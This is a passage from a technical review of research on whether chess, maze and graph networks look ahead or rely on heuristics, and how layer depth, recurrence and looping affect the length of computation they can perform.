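Repeated passes don't always help, either, because they are useful only if training teaches the network to use them well. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes image and video models that solved 38.3% and 40.5% of puzzles after a single step, but only 31.1% and 31.9% after the full sequence of steps. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a language model trained to reason in hidden steps before naming a chess move. Its rate of legal moves rose from 38% to 61% by the end of training, but it still found Stockfish's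 best move in only 9% of positions.

### From strength to lookahead

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain their networks' strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions absent from the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. They conclude that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But good heuristics also apply to new positions, so the networks could be using heuristics, lookahead or any mixture of the two.

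Heuristics are evidently enough to solve many chess puzzles. The two-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles with every move correct, although two layers leave little room for following a line of play. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) describes a network based on the wiring of an insect's brain that reached 63% on chess puzzles with only 232,912 trainable parameters.

Some strong moves also depend on knowledge that search doesn't provide. Monroe and Chalmers give an example from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela was in a losing position and built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. In one pass, CF-240M gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and predicted a draw as the most likely result. It can hardly have looked further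 ahead than Stockfish, so it must have recognized the type of position.

Miłosz and colleagues found that BT4 solves 93.9% of ordinary Lichess puzzles but only 60.0% of those rated 2400 or higher. Results on the harder puzzles look more promising as evidence about lookahead, but the ratings measure how hard people find a puzzle, not how many plies it requires.

Puzzles with longer solutions, like the longer mates in BT4's results, require more correct moves, so a lower solve rate does not necessarily mean that the first move was harder to find. The video model in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* solved 25.8% of puzzles that required three moves and 12.3% of those that required four or more, but it found the first move about equally often in both groups (57.4% and 57.1%).

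BT4 fails on some hard puzzles that a network with its 15 layers could solve. In 71% of the positions where it chose a wrong move, it ranked the right one second. After Miłosz and colleagues trained it on other puzzles for just 2,000 steps, it solved 68.0% of the hard ones without any added layers.

The training that made BT4 much better at puzzles also lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points, so solving puzzles and winning games are partly separate skills. Similarly, CF-6M is about 100 Elo points stronger than the 9-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues but solves 20 percentage points fewer puzzles. Since most of the evidence for lookahead in chess networks comes from tactical puzzles, a network's overall strength is a poor guide to how much it looks ahead.

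Testing networks on unfamiliar positions, as p.b. did to check Leela for search, should distinguish better between the explanations. Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9-million-parameter network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in normal chess.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed certain unusual positions from ChessBench, such as those with three white queens, and trained a 270-million-parameter policy network on the rest. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded kinds, compared with 58.8% of normal puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best.

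These results suggest that much of the networks' strength depends on familiar patterns. They don't rule out lookahead, because a network that looks ahead must still evaluate the positions it reaches, and those evaluations would also fail on a board full of knights.

### Draws by repetition and unfinished wins

Ruoss and colleagues describe two weaknesses that at first seem to show a lack of foresight. Their networks can let a game end in a draw by repeating a position three times, and they sometimes fail to finish games they are winning. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five.

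The repetition problem arises because the input describes only the current position. Even a perfect search couldn't detect a repetition of an earlier position without the game's history. Chessformers receive the last seven positions and a marker for repeated ones, so they at least have the information needed to detect repetitions.

The network's failure to finish some won games comes mainly from its training labels. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced mate a value of 100%, whatever its length. The highest of their 128 ranges begins at 99.2%, which the formula reaches at a lead of about 13 pawns. Mate in one, mate in five and a lead of 14 pawns therefore all have the same label, and a network that learned the labels perfectly would not favor the quickest win.

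Because the chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues has no memory, it can start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. It could find a mate in five on every move and never get closer to it. The DRC agents avoid this problem in Sokoban by carrying their plans from move to move. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, so their system relied on a search engine to finish some games.

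Tactical blunders are relevant to lookahead. Chess masters who reviewed the 270-million-parameter network's games found that a single mistake decided most of its losses to bots. In one game, it took a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop after a pawn advance cut off its retreat. The loss was only a few plies away, so 16 layers should have been enough to foresee it. The network may not have looked ahead in that position, or it may have represented the danger but given it too little weight, as T82 does with winning moves in forgotten puzzles.

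Adding an explicit search still makes all of these networks much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, T82's rating rose from 2292 to 2858 with 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that the rating of a network with 6.3 million parameters rose from 1658 to 3251 with 100,000 simulations per move. Any lookahead within a single pass therefore does not replace searches of these sizes.

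### Which networks researchers have examined

Without search, T82 was about as strong as the 270-million-parameter network in that tournament, at 2292 against 2299. Researchers have used patches and probes to find lookahead in T82, but nobody appears to have applied these methods to the networks of Ruoss and colleagues. The two networks may work differently despite their similar strength, because they learned from different data and T82 has to compare all its moves in one pass.

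There is also some internal evidence of lookahead in the strongest Chessformer. Miłosz and colleagues treat Leela-CF as the same network as BT4, in which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* followed how a future rook move affects the choice of the current move. For CF-240M, Monroe and Chalmers published only attention patterns. Most heads follow the movement of a particular piece, which would be useful for both lookahead and heuristics.

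*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a Chessformer that imitates human players of a chosen rating. When the researchers raised the rating setting without changing any weights, the network made more use of its deeper attention layers. They compare this to human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But deeper layers could also hold more refined heuristics, so this is not yet evidence that Maia-3 plans further ahead at higher ratings.

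The 136-million-parameter and 270-million-parameter networks of Ruoss and colleagues would make a good next test. Their weights are public, and they have the same width, training data and number of training steps, but one has 8 layers and the other 16. They also read the board one square per token, so the patches used on T82 should work on them with modest changes. The deeper network has twice as many parameters, which would complicate the comparison. But if its choices depended on moves further ahead than the 8-layer network's did, that would be much better evidence about depth than the 40-point Elo difference between them.

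## Maze and graph tasks in which depth and recurrence are varied on purpose

Mazes and graphs (sets of points joined by connections) let researchers change a network's size, depth or recurrence while holding the other two fixed. In chess, a network with more layers usually has more parameters too, and nobody knows how many steps of calculation a given position requires. Researchers can generate mazes and graphs in any size and solve them with simple known procedures, and the length of the path roughly measures the work involved. The networks also learn from correct answers rather than rewards, so luck in exploration doesn't affect training. These tasks are much simpler than games, however, because there is no opponent and nothing on the board moves.

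### The same depth with shared or separate weights

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, compared two versions of a convolutional network. The feedforward version stacks four-layer blocks, each with its own weights, while the recurrent version runs a single such block repeatedly. Both networks also have one input layer and three output layers, so 20 blocks or iterations make 84 layers. At that depth, both take the same number of serial steps, but the recurrent network has a twentieth of the weights in its blocks.

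Both versions trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels. They had to mark every pixel on the path from start to goal, and an answer with even one wrong pixel counted as incorrect. The test used 10,000 mazes of 13×13 pixels.

| Layers | Recurrent network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

The recurrent network did better at every depth, but only by a few percentage points. Running it for more iterations than in training helped much more. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and with five extra iterations they solved more than 70%.

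Extra iterations also let information travel further across the maze, which might have explained the gain. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues spread out the inputs of each convolution, so that it covered a wider area with the same number of weights and layers. With 36 layers, the recurrent network solved 50.5% of the larger mazes and the feedforward one 26.5%. The gap had widened, so distance alone can't account for it. In a simpler task, the networks had to report, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones up to that point was odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with extra iterations solved more than 90% of 40-bit strings, while feedforward networks with up to 528 layers never solved more than 53%.

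Both versions solved more than 97% of new mazes of the size they had trained on, including when they trained on 13×13 mazes. A feedforward network can therefore learn to solve these mazes well, and recurrence mainly helped the network apply its method to larger ones.

The third task was to find the first move in Lichess puzzles. The networks were trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles and tested on 100,000 harder ones. Recurrent networks solved more of the harder puzzles than non-recurrent ones, and extra iterations helped a little. They also solved more new puzzles of the easier kind (92% against 84%), so their advantage in chess didn't depend on the test being harder. Schwarzschild and colleagues also acknowledge that Lichess ratings may be a weak measure of the computation a puzzle requires.

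### Thousands of iterations

The 2021 networks got worse if they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking, and they made two changes to prevent it. The first was to feed the maze x back in at every iteration. If φ stands for the activations and r for the repeated block, the network computes

φ_k = r(φ_(k−1), x).

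Without x, the network has to preserve the maze itself through every iteration, and anything it loses is gone for good.

The second change was to the training. The researchers ran the network for a random number of iterations, treated the result as a new starting point, and trained it to reach the solution in a further random number of iterations, with at most 30 in total. The network can't rely on knowing which iteration it is on, so it has to learn a step that improves any partial solution. They combined this with ordinary training on full runs:

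loss = (1 − α) · loss of the full run + α · loss from the partial solution.

For mazes, the best value of α was only 0.01.

After training on 9×9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. With only the re-fed input they solved 83%, and without it they failed completely. A network run for 2,000 iterations solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 pixels and got only one pixel wrong in 20 of the others. It also solved examples of 801×801 pixels with 20,000 iterations.

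Each iteration applies five convolutional layers, so 2,000 iterations are about 10,000 layers in sequence. Reusing these layers keeps the network at 0.78 million parameters, fewer than DRC(1,1), while 10,000 separate layers of the same width would have about 1.5 billion. The DRC agents also receive the board again on every tick, but their routes still faded on large Sokoban levels, so re-feeding the input isn't always enough to preserve a route.

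The maze network recovers well from interference. When Bansal and colleagues set all its activations to zero after 50 iterations, it solved the maze again. When they replaced the activations with those from another maze, it returned to the solution for its input maze.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) retested the published network on 32 mazes of each size. On average, a pixel reached its final answer at iteration 6.2 in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes. The network's solutions to all the 9×9 mazes stayed correct from iteration 25 to iteration 120. But when the researchers froze each pixel's activations as soon as its answer had settled, the network solved none of these mazes. Pixels with settled answers apparently still contribute to the rest of the computation.

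In chess, the two changes raised accuracy on harder puzzles by only 4%, although they prevented the decline that other recurrent networks showed after about 70 iterations. Solving a larger maze mostly takes more of the same steps, while solving a harder chess puzzle probably also takes knowledge that the network didn't learn from the easy ones.

Mazes with longer paths can be harder to solve even when the maze size stays the same. *LoopFit* (2026) adds repeated refinement to a pretrained image generator, which then draws the path. On mazes with a median path of 202 moves, it solved all 100 and the best competing method solved 95. On mazes of the same size with a median path of 609 moves, the scores were 94 and 85.

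### A procedure that fits the training mazes

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, confirmed that Bansal and colleagues' network can solve large mazes. Given 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze up to 99×99. The training mazes all started at a dead end and had no loops. When the researchers let the start be anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also fell rapidly when they opened some walls to create loops. Extra iterations did not help in either case.

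The network's errors suggest that it had learned something like dead-end filling. This simple procedure fills in every open square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the path is left. A loop has no dead end, so the procedure never removes it, and the network likewise tended to mark the whole loop as part of the path. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes and found the same output in 98.8% of them, including wrong answers. The match isn't complete, because dead-end filling would have solved the mazes whose start wasn't at a dead end.

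Dead-end filling applies a local rule many times, without following a route from the start or comparing routes. A network that uses it still takes longer on larger mazes and solves more of them with extra iterations, as one would also expect of a network that explores routes.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns a goal that agrees with the intended goal during training but not elsewhere. Here the learned goal would be to remove dead ends, and the intended goal was to find the shortest path. They tried to correct this by training new networks on mazes with loops. Opening 1% of the walls raised overall accuracy sharply. But networks trained with more loops did worse on larger mazes, and they couldn't match the networks' behaviour to any known procedure.

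Bansal and colleagues thought their network kept its answers because its activations settled at a fixed point. Later work found that in 98 of 100 mazes of 59×59 pixels, the activations kept alternating between two states. The network can still keep its answer because its output layers can turn both states into the same path.

### How much each layer of a transformer adds

Attention isn't limited to neighbouring points, so the length of the path a transformer can cover depends on how each layer uses the connections it makes.

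*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, trained on trees of 16 points. The input lists the tree's connections in random order, followed by the goal and the root. The network must name the points on the path from the root to the goal, one at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

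The network chooses a step by working backwards from the goal. Its first layer reads the connections, storing the name of each upper point with the point below it. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the point above the one it has reached. If the path is root, A, B, C, goal, the second layer finds C, the third finds B, and the fourth finds A, the correct first step. Six layers can trace back five connections this way. Each point in a tree has only one point above it, so the network never has to choose between routes and can look ahead without searching.

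Brinkmann and colleagues checked the mechanism by replacing a head's output with its output from a different tree that had the same point at the same height above the goal. Performance hardly changed for paths of up to five connections, as expected if the head contributes only the identity of that point.

The network has too few layers to climb longer paths from a single point, so it also climbs from several other points at the same time and stores these shorter pieces in parts of its input that it no longer needs. Later layers join pieces that overlap. When the researchers overwrote the stored pieces, the network's choices got substantially worse only on paths longer than five connections. The network also has a fallback heuristic that favours next points with further points below them.

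Climbing extends the path by one step per layer, while joining two path segments of equal length doubles the length covered. The table lists the longest path each method can cover once the network has read the connections.

| Layers after reading | Each adds one step | Each doubles the reach | Each triples the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

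A 20-step path takes 20 layers with the first method, 5 with the second and 3 with the third. A 609-step path takes 609, 10 and 6 layers, respectively.

Tripling is possible because attention both compares points and copies information between them. Suppose each point has a record of all the points within r steps. Attention can match it with any point whose record overlaps its own, up to 2r steps away, and copy that point's record, which extends r steps further, for a total reach of 3r. If a matrix A records which points are within reach of each other, one attention layer can compute A · Aᵀ · A, or A³ when connections run both ways. The faster methods need more storage than climbing because they store all the reachable points for every point, while climbing only requires the network to store the point it has reached.

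A transformer can learn the doubling method through training. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* traced the computation in its six-layer transformer by changing individual attention weights. The network kept a set of reachable points for every point in the graph in parallel, and each layer merged sets. It solved searches of up to 20 steps, far more than six layers could cover by adding one step each. Many merges were smaller than they could have been because the network had more layers than it needed. A version trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also solve searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

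### What any fixed number of layers leaves out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, consider graphs of every size. They prove that a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of points n. It needs

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers,

which is 30 for 64 points and 32 for 128. The two layers in the middle are the same ones each time, and every repetition doubles the length of path they have checked. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the problem for graphs of every size, provided that a widely believed conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits is true. Making the transformer wider is a poor substitute, because its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

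The positive result relies on an idealized transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring positions, uses more precise numbers as the input grows, and has n³ blank tokens to work in, or 262,144 for 64 points. Merrill and Sabharwal note that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but their construction would then need about 10²⁸ blank tokens. The formula gives a sufficient number of layers, which may be far above the minimum. With tripling, four layers cover any path among 64 points.

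They also trained transformers on a task in which the network reads a list of ways to rearrange five objects and gives the combined result after each one. Some networks had 6 to 24 layers at a fixed width, and others had six layers at different widths. For each combination of depth and width, they recorded the longest list that the best of several training runs could handle with 95% accuracy. According to their fitted curves, a network with six layers and a width of 512 handles about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, and doubling the depth raises it to about 55. Doubling the width also roughly quadruples the parameters, whereas doubling the depth only doubles them, so depth is the better use of parameters on this task.

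A network can also gain serial steps by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives weights that let a single-layer transformer find a path through a tree by writing out one node at a time.

### Why training may miss a solution that exists

To prove that a network can represent a search, researchers choose its weights by hand. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the average error on the training examples. It does not favor the weights used in the proof, so if a shortcut also reduces the error, training may strengthen the shortcut. Training may also stall long before it reaches the weights in the proof.

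In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure whose cause is known. They trained a two-layer transformer to determine which points in a random graph of 20 points are connected. It was almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points. Two layers are just enough for these chains, whose longest path has nine steps, because each layer can triple the distance covered. Adding layers and trying many training settings didn't help.

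To find the cause, they analysed a simplified transformer and proved that its weights divide into two parts. One part passes information only along connections, which is how the network traces paths. The other spreads information about how many connections each point has, which supports the heuristic that two points with many connections are probably linked. This is usually true in random graphs. If two points are linked by a ten-step path, a two-layer network can't trace it, so training can reduce the error on that pair only by strengthening the heuristic. Training on pairs that aren't linked weakens it. How much the network relies on the heuristic therefore depends on how many of the training paths are too long for it to trace. The analysis assumes that no weights are negative and that the network treats all points alike, but trained networks came close to the predicted pattern without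 these constraints.

An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to solve the chains once Ye, Fu and colleagues removed every graph with a path longer than nine steps from its training data. Training on examples that were too easy also hurt performance. A one-layer network can cover three steps, but it failed on three-step paths after training on paths of at most two. Including a small share of paths that were too long did no harm.

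Something similar could happen in games, though no one seems to have tested it. Training on positions that need a longer plan than a network can compute might strengthen its heuristics. More positions would exceed this limit for a shallow network than for a deep one, so the shallow network might fail to learn even the short plans it has enough layers to compute.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports training eight-layer transformers on graphs of different sizes, with 14 runs per size and 236 million examples per run. Many runs learned the task on small graphs, but almost none did on the largest. The researchers then kept the graphs at 31 points and varied the number of parameters. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner but did not consistently need less training to get past it. A program generated new examples throughout training, so more data of the same kind was not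 an obvious remedy.

When the network could write out its search, it needed only three or four layers, whatever the size of the graph. Training still became harder on larger graphs. In one version of this task, larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation in total. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* leaves open whether much larger networks, a gradual increase in difficulty, or looped transformers would do better.

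### Looped transformers

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which repeat their layers, on addition, mathematical problems and a task that requires following a chain of references. A transformer with k layers that ran L times did nearly as well as one with kL separate layers, and much better than one that ran its k layers once, so these tasks evidently depend more on depth than on the number of parameters.

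Looped networks can also be made deeper after training by running more iterations. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to combine up to five facts. With more iterations, the networks could combine more than five. But too many iterations made their predictions worse, which prevented them from handling very long chains of facts.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain why a looped network can improve at first and then fail. They trained a simplified transformer with three loops to recognize connected points in chains of four. When they tested it on chains of 16, six loops gave a perfect answer, while fewer or more gave errors. After t loops, the network holds

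H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

P describes how a signal spreads from each point to its neighbours, and E is a matrix in which all pairs of points look the same. Each loop triples the number of spreading steps. Three loops make 27 steps, more than the 15 needed to get from one end of the long chain to the other, but the signal that arrives is still too weak for the network to detect the connection.

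The factor γ causes the later failure. Training makes it slightly less than 1 because the signal hasn't spread evenly through each chain after three loops, and shrinking the whole term reduces the remaining error. If γ is 0.999, 99% of the term remains after three loops, 69% after six, and only 4% after eight. The result is then close to E, so the network wrongly predicts connections between separate chains. The fading routes in large Sokoban levels had a similar cause, a small loss that compounds with every repetition. Yang and colleagues show that training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and gives the network a wider range of useful loops, but can make training much slower.

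Some researchers try to prevent overthinking by making the network settle at a fixed point. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this is the wrong target for a network that must keep simulating new states, such as the successive patterns of a cellular automaton. A maze doesn't change while the network works on it, so the network can settle once it has found the path. A chess network that used each loop to play out another ply would have to keep updating its representation of the board and stop at the right ply.
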